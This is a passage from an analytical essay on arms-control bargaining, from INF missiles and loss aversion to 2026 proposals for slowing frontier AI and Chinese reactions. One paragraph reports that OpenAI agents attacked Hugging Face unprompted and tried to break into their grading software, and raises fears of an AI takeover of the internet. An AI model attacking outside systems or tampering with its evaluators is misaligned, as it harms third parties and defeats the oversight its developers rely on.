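Like any freeze, the moratorium favoured the side that had already deployed. Russia would have kept the four battalions that American officials had counted, while NATO would have had no land-based missiles to match them. Brezhnev's offers would have had a similar effect on a larger scale.

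Brezhnev never denied that the SS-20 was an intermediate-range missile, so negotiators could argue about how many the Soviet Union should scrap. In 1982 Nitze and Kvitsinsky worked out a compromise, though both governments rejected it. In 2019, however, the Russian government could not offer to scrap some of its 9M729s as treaty violations without conceding that it had broken the treaty.

NATO's own demand looked much like the zero option. Russia was to destroy a deployed missile, and in return NATO would at most refrain from deploying missiles it did not yet have. Unlike Reagan, however, NATO was asking for something Moscow had already promised in 1987. Gorbachev had made a similar argument about SDI and the ABM Treaty.

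NATO had a better reason for refusing the moratorium than the military balance, because accepting it in place of the INF Treaty would have rewarded Russia for breaking the treaty. Russia would have kept the banned missile and gained a promise that no American missiles would come to Europe. Other governments might have concluded that they could get better terms by breaking a treaty.

Refusing also had a drawback. NATO had no missiles of its own ready for Europe, so for the next few years it could in practice either accept a weak limit on Russian missiles or leave Russia to set its own. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists think Russia may have formed a fifth battalion since 2019. A properly inspected version of the 2020 offer might have kept the 9M729 out of European Russia for a while, with little military sacrifice by NATO. It is hard to know whether Putin would have accepted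 the necessary inspections, since nobody put his willingness to the test before the invasion.

### The missiles planned for Germany

At the NATO summit in July 2024, President Joe Biden and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, announced that the United States would send a battalion with long-range missiles to Germany in 2026. The battalion would have Tomahawks with a range of more than 1,500 kilometres, SM-6 missiles and a new hypersonic weapon called Dark Eagle. According to The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026), it was a stopgap while six European countries developed their own missiles. The weapons were conventional, so they did not conflict with Stoltenberg's 2019 assurance, but the INF Treaty would have banned the land-based Tomahawk, and the moratorium Putin offered would have kept it out of Germany.

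Meanwhile, the US Army had begun sending launchers abroad. It took the Typhon to the Philippines for exercises in 2024 and to Australia in July 2025. The first Dark Eagle unit to go abroad also went to Australia that month. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said the same month that Germany was interested in buying Typhons.

On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. In a statement carried by TASS, it said that the conditions for observing the moratorium no longer existed and complained of movement towards the "de facto deployment" of American missiles in Europe and Asia. *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025), an Associated Press report in Millennium Post, adds that the ministry cited the plans for Germany.

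Russia originally pledged to hold back its missiles in each region until the United States deployed missiles there. Moscow could argue that this had happened in Asia, although the United States had sent the Typhon there for exercises. In Europe the battalion was only planned, so Russia gave up its restraint there partly because of weapons that had not arrived. Brezhnev had similarly reserved the right to end his freeze if NATO made "practical preparations".

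Russia had already shown little restraint before the ministry's announcement. In November 2024 it had fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Three days before the announcement, Putin said that serial production had begun, and the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, expected to have the missile in his country in 2026.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon said it would not send the battalion to Germany. The Irish Times attributed the decision to a quarrel between President Donald Trump and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, over the war in Iran. Pistorius said later that month that the decision was not yet final, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Alwakeel News' *بعد قرار واشنطن .. هل أصبحت أوروبا أكثر عرضة للخطر؟*.

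In June Politico reported that the Pentagon feared provoking Russia and was short of missiles. Europe Sun's *US backs out of Germany-Tomahawk missile deal over Russia fears* relied on RT for this account, and RT, as a Russian state broadcaster, has an obvious interest in the claim that the Pentagon feared provoking Russia. The shortage is easier to believe, because the Financial Times also described American supplies as very limited after recent wars.

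Putin had spent years seeking an American promise to keep these missiles out of Europe. In 2026 the United States dropped its main plan to send them there, apparently without asking Russia for anything in return. If NATO had accepted his offer in 2020, the United States would have traded away a battalion it later decided not to send.

Most of the new missiles European governments are planning to fill the gap are due from 2027, according to YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report of early November. Experts cited in the Financial Times report expect the joint European programme for ranges above 2,000 kilometres to take until the 2030s. So in late 2026 Russia has deployed the 9M729 and is producing the Oreshnik, while most of the European missiles meant to answer them are still planned. Russia also no longer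 claims to be limiting its deployments.

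## How to value a promise not to build

Brezhnev had to decide what an American promise to cancel missiles was worth to him, as the British and Japanese governments had once had to do with American battleships. A short calculation separates the judgments involved. Call the country that would scrap deployed weapons the recipient, because it receives the promise, and the country that would cancel a planned weapon the promiser. The recipient has to estimate four things:

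- G, the value to it of the weapons it would give up
- H, the harm that the planned weapon would do to it
- p, the probability that the promiser would deploy the weapon without an agreement
- q, the probability that the promiser would break an agreement and deploy the weapon anyway

The recipient's expected harm is p × H without an agreement and q × H with one. The promise is worth the difference, (p − q) × H, and the recipient gains from the trade if this difference is more than G.

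### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the recipient values its deployed missiles at 60 points, expects the planned missiles to do it 100 points of harm, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the promise will be broken. These numbers are hypothetical.

| | 40% chance of deployment | 100% chance of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without an agreement | 40 | 100 |
| Expected harm with an agreement | 10 | 10 |
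| Value of the promise | 30 | 90 |
| Value of the missiles given up | 60 | 60 |
| Result for the recipient | loses 30 | gains 30 |

The terms and the missiles are the same in both columns. The offer goes from bad to good only because the recipient has become sure that the planned missiles will be deployed. With these numbers, it breaks even when the probability of deployment is 70 per cent. So a Soviet official who refused the zero option in 1981 and one who accepted similar terms after the deployments of 1983 could both have been right, even if they differed only in how likely they thought deployment was.

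Whether the promiser gains also depends on how likely it was to deploy. Suppose its planned missiles would be worth 80 points to it, and the removal of the recipient's missiles 70. If it has only a 40 per cent chance of deploying, it gives up an expected 32 points by cancelling and gains 38 overall. If it is certain to deploy, it gives up the full 80 and loses 10 overall. When both governments estimate the same probability of deployment, both gain only if it lies between 70 and about 88 per cent. Below that range the recipient should refuse, and above it the promiser should not make the offer.

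That upper limit depends on why the promiser wants the weapon. Schmidt thought NATO's missiles would lose most of their value once the SS-20 was gone, so he could have offered to cancel them however likely they were to be deployed. In Quinlan's view, NATO would lose more by cancelling them the closer they came to deployment.

The table also applies only if the offer is a last chance. If the recipient expects the offer to stay open, it can wait and see whether the missiles arrive. Suppose deployment is 80 per cent likely. Accepting at once gains the recipient 10 points. Waiting gives it an 80 per cent chance of making the 30-point trade later and a 20 per cent chance of keeping its missiles and facing nothing new, which is worth 24 points on average. In this example, waiting is better at any probability below 100 per cent. A promiser who wants an early answer therefore has to convince the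 recipient that the terms will get worse. The example leaves out the harm to the recipient of living with the new missiles until it makes a deal. The Soviet Union did wait, and gave up more in 1987 than Reagan had asked for in 1981.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula uses the same H whether or not the recipient still has its own weapons, although a new missile is probably more dangerous to a country that has just scrapped the missiles it would have used to respond. The danger depends on how quickly each side can rebuild. If the promiser needs two years to revive a cancelled missile and the recipient needs five to replace what it destroyed, a broken promise leaves the recipient exposed for three years. The recipient can reduce that risk by scrapping its weapons in stages or by limiting the promiser's preparations, as Hughes tried to do by proposing a ban on making parts for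 unauthorised battleships.

Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a missile, but to verify a promise not to build, they have to keep checking that no weapon has been built. Better inspection makes cheating less likely and gives the recipient more time to react. If it lowered the risk of a broken promise from 10 per cent to 2, it would add 8 points to the promise's value in either column of the table. That gain is proportionally larger for a promise worth 30 points, because the weapon might never have been built anyway, than for one worth 90.

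The money that the promiser would still save by cancelling should count toward the value of the promise, but money already spent should not. Yet Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, discuss evidence that decision makers often persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. This tendency seems stronger when a group decides and when the person who made the original decision is still in charge, both of which are common in governments.

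The harm a weapon does is also hard to measure on a single scale. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stablization* (Schelling, 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling attributed much of a recent, widespread change in thinking about arms control to a new focus on guarding against surprise attack. If surprise is the main worry, a few fast, accurate missiles can do more harm than many slow ones. That is one reason 108 Pershing IIs mattered much more to Moscow than their share of the warheads would suggest.

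In *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities*, Iklé and Leites (1961) doubted that formal models of bargaining could add much more than broad generalisations to the study of political negotiation. As their title suggests, one weakness of the formula is that it takes G and H as fixed, when negotiators spend much of their time trying to change how much the other side wants things.

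### Programmes started in order to sell them

If governments can get a rival to remove deployed weapons by promising not to build their own, they have a reason to start programmes they do not want. In the example, a government with no intention of deploying a missile could announce one, persuade its rival that deployment was 40 per cent likely, and ask for anything worth up to 30 points in return for not building it. If the announcement and a few tests set it back 5 points, it could still gain far more than it lost.

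Critics and officials were already arguing about such programmes during the SALT talks, the subject of Bresler and Gray's *The bargaining chip and SALT* (1977). A bargaining chip has value only if the other side believes that the government holding it would really build it. That government therefore has to act as if it wants the weapon, by asking the legislature for money, signing contracts and explaining to the public why the weapon is necessary. Each step creates people who do want it. By the time the other side is ready to make a concession in return, the government may be unable or unwilling to give the weapon up. Carter offered to give up the MX in 1977, but a year later his negotiators were protecting the right to deploy it. Some of Reagan's advisers had a similar problem with SDI, because they considered it a bargaining chip and he did not.

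Bargaining chips work even less well for a government that also insists on equality. Suppose two rivals both refuse to sign any treaty that leaves them behind. If one starts a new programme to have something to trade, the other has a reason to match it before negotiating. Both then have a weapon that neither wanted, and they still have to agree on how to get rid of it.

A state offered a promise not to build can protect itself by making concessions only for work it can see. Hughes's rule for valuing unfinished warships was a crude version of this. Such a rule would make it pointless to announce a programme just to trade it away. But it would also undervalue a serious programme in its early years, when cancelling it saves the most money.

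### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

War harms both sides, so two governments that could foresee the outcome should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why even rational governments sometimes fail to. One is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is that they may be unable to bind themselves to keep a bargain. A failed arms negotiation is much less serious than a war, but both problems also affect a promise not to build weapons.

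The promiser usually knows more than anyone else about p, the chance that it would deploy. But it gains by exaggerating p, and the recipient gains by pretending to doubt it, so neither can take the other's statements at face value. Visible preparations matter because a bluffing government can say it will deploy as easily as a sincere one, but is less likely to pay for bases. NATO's problem in 1981 was that the Dutch and Belgian governments' hesitation was visible too.

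Fearon's second problem would remain even if both sides knew the true figures. Giving up weapons, unlike giving up most things that governments trade, changes how well each side can bargain afterwards. A recipient that scraps its missiles may be too weak to punish the promiser for reviving the cancelled programme, or to resist new demands. Even if the promiser was sincere when it signed, the recipient has to worry about what that government, or the next one, will want once the balance has changed. Gromyko had this fear in 1977, when he asked Vance whether every new American administration would throw away what the last one had agreed.

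Some disputes seem impossible to settle because nobody can divide the thing in dispute. Powell (2006) argues that these, too, are really commitment problems. The 1981 argument over a compromise supports him. Missiles are easy to divide by number, but part of the case for zero was that the United States could not rely on its allies to deploy their share under any limit above zero.

### Why giving something up feels worse

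So far we have assumed that both governments weigh gains and losses equally. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people generally do not. In an experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, researchers gave coffee mugs to half the people in a classroom and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. The others could choose between a mug and money, and named the sum they would find as attractive as the mug. Both groups faced the same choice, because everyone would go home with either a mug or cash. But the owners valued the mug at $7.12 and the others at $3.50.

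Kahneman and Tversky applied loss aversion to disarmament. A government sees its own cuts as losses and the other side's cuts as gains, so if losses weigh more than gains, a fair exchange will seem unfair to both sides. Kahneman and Renshon call this concession aversion. Renshon told Harvard Magazine that a loss has about 2.5 times the impact of an equal gain, and that if each side cuts 100 missiles, neither will think the other's cut makes up for its own.

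A trade of deployed weapons for planned ones should make this worse, because only one side gives up something it already has. If the recipient in the earlier example counts its own losses double, as the mug owners roughly did, giving up its missiles feels like losing 120 points. It would then refuse a promise worth 90, even if it were certain the planned missiles were coming. The promiser is cancelling weapons it never had, and is likely to feel that as a missed gain. It may sincerely think its sacrifice is bigger than the recipient can see.

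People also adjust to gains faster than to losses. Kahneman and Renshon imagine a country that captures territory and soon sees it as its own, while the country that lost it still thinks of the old border as normal. Any settlement then looks like a loss to one of them. Something similar seems to have happened with the SS-20. By 1981 Soviet leaders measured every proposal against the arsenal they had, while many in NATO measured it against the years before the missile arrived. In Maresca's model (*Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, 2025), such conflicting reference points can make conflict unavoidable even when both sides have full information and can keep their promises.

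A freeze has the opposite appeal because it asks the owner of deployed weapons to change nothing. Livneh explains that loss aversion makes people give extra weight to how a change might leave them worse off, so they tend to prefer things as they are. This preference may partly explain why Soviet and later Russian leaders kept proposing a freeze and seemed to regard it as reasonable, although they also had obvious military reasons to do so.

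Loss aversion has exceptions. People do not seem to mind parting with goods that they hold only to trade, and experienced traders show little loss aversion even with their own possessions. A leader who has decided that a missile is a bargaining chip should therefore find it easier to give up. In February 1987 Gorbachev talked about whether he could "sell" the SS-20, and within months he had. The officers who were proud of the SS-23 found that missile much harder to lose, which fits other research cited by Kahneman and Renshon that links loss aversion to emotional attachment.

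Fear of looking foolish also makes concessions harder. Negotiators expect to especially regret trusting an opponent who then cheats them. Andropov told his audience that the Soviet leaders were not naive, and Gorbachev said at Reykjavik that people in Moscow would call him a fool.

A related mistake could have inflated G, the value of the weapons given up. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a game with a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have either a certain $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45. They had to choose in advance, and 74 per cent chose the $30. When the researchers offered the same odds in a single step, a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, only 42 per cent did. People in the first version had apparently ignored the 75 per cent chance that the game would end before the second stage. Kahneman and Renshon think that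 Israeli opponents of returning the Sinai peninsula to Egypt made a similar error. The land would certainly have helped Israel if there was another war, but returning it might make war less likely. Gorbachev was considering the likelihood of war, which military planners tend to leave out, when he told his defence minister that there would be no war with Britain or France.

None of this proves that loss aversion decided any real negotiation. The mug experiment involved a few dollars in a classroom, and a general who refuses to scrap a missile may be right that his country needs it. Kahneman and Renshon say that the experiments they rely on did not involve conflict, and that psychology can neither predict nor fully explain what national leaders do. They offer the biases as patterns for historians to look for.

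### The same proposal from Reagan and from Gorbachev

The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger studied a different source of mistrust, which they called reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent has made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross 1995) describes an experiment in which researchers stopped pedestrians in the San Francisco area in 1986 and showed them a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. The plan was much like the one Gorbachev had announced that January. The researchers told some people that it came from Reagan, some that it came from Gorbachev and others that it came from unnamed strategic analysts.

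| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides equally |
|---|---|
| Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

Reagan's name raised the figure by 10 points over the neutral version, while Gorbachev's lowered it by 36, so most of the effect came from distrust of the opponent rather than loyalty to the president.

The pedestrians may have been rational despite this result. Gorbachev presumably thought any plan he proposed was good for the Soviet Union, and someone who knew little about missiles could reasonably take that as a warning. But it would be a mistake to assume that whatever helps one side must hurt the other. The unsigned American paper of November 1981 came close to assuming this when it argued that any terms Moscow would readily accept must be bad for the United States.

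Ross and Stillinger's sample also limits what the experiment can show. The pedestrians came from one part of California, probably spent a few minutes on the question and had nothing at stake. A negotiator has months to study the terms and a staff to work out their effects.

Later experiments tested the idea on people living through the conflict in question. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found that Israeli Jews rated a real plan by their own government lower when they believed it was Palestinian. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when it was attributed to the other side. Jewish hawks, but not doves, also thought that a proposal from Israel's own dovish government was bad for Israel. People therefore seem to devalue proposals from anyone they regard as an opponent,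 including politicians in their own country. Weinberger's allies and Haig's could have distrusted each other's drafts in the same way.

An opponent's response to an offer can affect how people value it as much as who made it. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews read about a concession their own side had offered and a report that the Palestinians had either accepted or rejected it. The report changed how they evaluated the concession, although the terms stayed the same. A government that welcomes an offer too warmly may therefore make the offer harder for the other side to defend at home.

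These studies support the original finding, but they asked members of the public about peace plans and did not repeat the survey about nuclear weapons. Researchers can recruit people closer to real decisions. Lin and Ralston (2026), for example, surveyed American policymakers, think tank researchers and academics, as well as the public, about which diplomatic signals from China might make it seem less threatening. An experiment that gave a similar sample an arms proposal and varied its supposed author would be much better evidence about how governments judge offers.

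### Three meanings of "one-sided"

Officials who called an offer one-sided could have meant that its numbers were unequal, that it was worth more to one country than to the other, or just that it sounded like something an opponent would propose.

Unequal cuts are the easiest thing to check, but on their own they are weak evidence that a deal is bad for the side giving up more. The 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,000 more missiles than the United States, and Gorbachev still thought it was worth signing. Hughes's plan asked Britain to scrap nearly twice as much finished tonnage as the United States, but Britain signed a treaty based on it and avoided an expensive naval arms race.

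An offer can set equal limits for both sides and still be worth more to one of them. Carter's proposed limit of 150 heavy missiles applied to both countries, but only the Soviet Union had any to scrap. Historians have argued that American negotiators in the SALT talks tried to limit Soviet advantages, including in numbers, while leaving advanced American technology unrestricted. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) extends this argument to the Reagan and Bush administrations, which it says pursued the same competitive aims using the language of strategic stability. Soviet complaints about terms that looked equal were therefore not always propaganda.

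An official can test whether an offer only looks unequal by asking what the same terms would be worth if an ally had proposed them. If the answer changes, the official should be able to explain why the opponent's identity matters. There may be a real reason to expect cheating, which belongs in the formula as a higher q. Without such a reason, the official should value the offer the same whoever proposed it.

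An offer can be worth accepting even if it really is worth more to the other side. If both governments in the invented example put the chance of deployment at 72 per cent, the promiser gains about 12 points from the trade and the recipient gains 2, so the recipient is still better off than without an agreement. But if the two are rivals, the recipient also has to consider what the promiser could do with its gain. If the recipient expects it to help the promiser build new weapons or make harder demands in the next negotiation, it may have good reason to refuse.

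## Proposals to slow frontier AI and China's replies

In 2026 many of the people who build the most capable AI systems began asking governments for a way to slow that work. American companies lead in frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. A fixed limit on models not yet trained would therefore restrain American companies first. But the proposals also cover things that already exist, such as chips, chip-making machines and rented computing power, and Chinese newspapers and the experts they quoted mostly attacked those parts.

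### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other founders signed the letter. A day later the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

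The signers used "automated development" to mean AI systems doing the research behind the next generation of AI systems. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to this, and that it was hard to predict how much progress would then speed up.

The signers wanted the ability to slow frontier AI but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to use "if it ever becomes necessary". The signers wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). In their central request, they set no cap or date and asked nothing specific of China.

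They also acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they stopped together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

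### Amodei's plan and its condition

About six weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked, and had tried to break into the software grading them. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

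He proposed that companies take longer to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so, but he did not propose that companies stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in the pause that others called for in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones.

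The plan has three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

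According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He offered the SALT agreements as a model for one of the higher levels, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

According to Bauschard's (2026) summary in *The Race to What?*, Amodei held that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead were eight months and Chinese companies kept to their present pace, American companies could delay their progress by up to eight months before China overtook them. Amodei thought that Chinese developers would run the risks that American ones were trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China would be able to militarily dominate democracies.

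This condition helps explain why so much of a plan for slowing down is about holding China back. Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted it to act against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres outside China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists two more demands, for better protection against model theft and for measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

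If these measures worked, the American lead would grow, and American companies could spend more time on safety without losing that lead. Amodei expected the measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that draws heavily on China's Global Times.

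His company, Anthropic, had wanted a bigger lead before he proposed the slowdown. It had argued that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in frontier capabilities if they stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls. It thought such a lead would also help Western efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would want the export controls with or without a slowdown.

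### A draft treaty with numbers

Neither the letter nor Amodei's three steps set a numerical limit on AI. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, had proposed one in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal but monitored.

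A capability cap is a fixed limit on how capable any party's AI systems may be. MIRI's team limited computing power instead because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run, while there is no agreed way to measure capability. The leading models of 2025 had already taken far more than 10²⁴ operations to train. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI applications but stop both countries from training replacements on that scale, so it would work much like a freeze. It would also ban research that could lead to superhuman AI with less computing power.

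| Proposal | Restraint on future AI | Demands about what already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Develop the means to slow down if necessary | None in the central request |
| Amodei, for democratic countries | Slow down, but by no more than the American lead | Outside evaluators inside companies |
| Amodei, for China | Possible agreements, from a bioweapons ban to a full pause | No advanced chips or chip-making equipment from the US, no remote use of data centres abroad, no unauthorised distillation |
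| MIRI's draft treaty, for both countries | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Owners move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres |

### What China would lose now

Amodei's demands would not require China to delete a model or destroy a chip. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and he wanted it to keep and strengthen those controls. But Chinese companies would lose some things they were using in 2026, including computing power rented abroad and the outputs of American models.

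American companies say that Chinese developers use those outputs on a large scale. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a campaign of 151 million exchanges, attributed to Alibaba, that concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect users who copy it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data collected by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China also offer access to Anthropic's models through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and the answers as training data. These figures come from companies with a commercial interest in stopping the practice, but the resale market suggests that the demand is real.

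The United States and its companies can impose most of these restrictions without China's consent. But under an agreement to limit future models, each government would want to check what the other was doing. The columnist in The New Indian Express objects to the comparison with SALT for this reason. A satellite could count missile launchers, but a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei said compliance would be difficult to verify and conceded that companies might find ways around limits on inputs such as computing power. MIRI's team proposed tracking chips and monitoring how their owners use them, which would mean inspectors in both Chinese and American data centres.

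### The replies from Beijing

On 14 September, when a reporter asked about Amodei's essay, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also called on all parties to work together. In the quoted remarks, he did not mention any of the plan's terms.

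It is less clear whether the commerce ministry was answering Amodei. According to Stan, the ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But KPBS connects the ministry's comments to a warning from a few days before the essay, in which the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. The ministry called that claim groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

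The state newspapers were harsher than the foreign ministry. In an editorial on 13 September, Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said it was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Alberto attributes the first phrase to Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but it seems to have come from the newspaper.

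The next day, China Daily, which the state also owns, published an editorial calling the position of Amodei and the two rival executives who had backed him, Altman and Elon Musk, a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their position to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," the newspaper wrote. It argued that American restrictions were moving from hardware to software because earlier chip controls had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. But it also wanted the United States and China to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed the planned talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

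Global Times also quoted several Chinese experts, none of them speaking for the government. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by accepting the need to cooperate with China while calling for restrictions to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said technology companies had strong short-term incentives to make AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is.

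Xiang's criticism is partly right. Amodei's plan is internally consistent, since he wanted a longer lead so that American companies could slow down and still be ahead. But he also hoped the Chinese government would cooperate later, and it had no reason to like a plan that began by weakening Chinese companies. Xiao and Liu were right that Anthropic had a commercial interest in the controls, although that does not show that Amodei was wrong about the risks.

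*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites three more experts who spoke to Global Times. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecom industry, thought American companies had become nervous because Chinese models were improving so fast. "No company will actually slow down," he said. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at another trade institute, blamed American zero-sum thinking.

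These officials, editors and experts accused the United States of trying to contain China. None complained, as Brezhnev had about the zero option, of having to give up something real for something hypothetical. Ma came closest to that complaint, but he doubted that American companies would keep a promise to slow down, and did not discuss what the promise would be worth if they kept it. These statements all reached foreign readers in English, and people writing in Chinese may have made that complaint.

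Amodei's plan also gave Chinese critics little reason to complain of an unfair trade, because it did not offer an American slowdown in exchange for anything China already had. American companies would slow down by up to the length of their lead, and Washington would restrict chips, whether or not China agreed to anything, so the critics had only the restrictions to object to.

### China's own warning

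China published an updated framework for governing AI safety on the same day that its foreign ministry criticised Amodei. The Standardisation Administration of China drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the drafters saw AI tending towards "recursive self-improvement", the process that worried Amodei. They wrote that the speed and direction of the technology "may exceed human anticipation and control".

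The framework calls for "attention and vigilance" toward this possibility, which is much weaker than a promise to slow down. It also came from a standards body, not from the officials who would negotiate a treaty. It is still better evidence of official concern than a newspaper editorial, because it was drafted under the supervision of Chinese regulators and was not a reply to an American proposal.

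Chinese institutions rejected Amodei's plan but accepted one of his main reasons for it. Reactive devaluation may explain part of the mistrust, since the plan came from an American executive. But Amodei had openly said he wanted to widen the American lead, which gave Chinese readers a good reason to dislike the plan whoever had written it.

A column in The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country AI race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In one of its four outcomes, the leading country pauses while the trailing one sprints to catch up. Greater fear of a catastrophe makes the trailing country stop sprinting, but cutting its supply of chips does not. The columnist complains that Amodei nevertheless wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing information on incidents with Beijing.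 If the model is roughly right, evidence that persuades Chinese officials of the danger may do more for an agreement than export controls, although the controls could still give American companies more time.

### Opposition in Washington

President Trump rejected a slowdown on 14 September. He called the demands for government action part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to be accountable for what they built but also thought it was important to stay ahead of China.

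Amodei had cited Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, and he told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. The Chinese experts Qi quoted concluded that the two American camps did not really disagree. Both camps did want the United States to stay ahead, but Amodei was willing to use up some of the lead to make AI safer, while Trump and Johnson were not, which would greatly affect how fast American companies moved.

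Bauschard questioned the aim. He agreed that the United States could not stop while China continued, but thought that Amodei had not explained what a lead in AI consisted of or how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination. One country might have the best model while the other used AI in more factories. He also feared that a very large American lead would make Beijing think it had little time left to act. He cited a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought American companies were about to build AI with general human-level abilities. If so, widening the lead to gain time for safety work could provoke one of these responses.

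### The dialogue and the months after it

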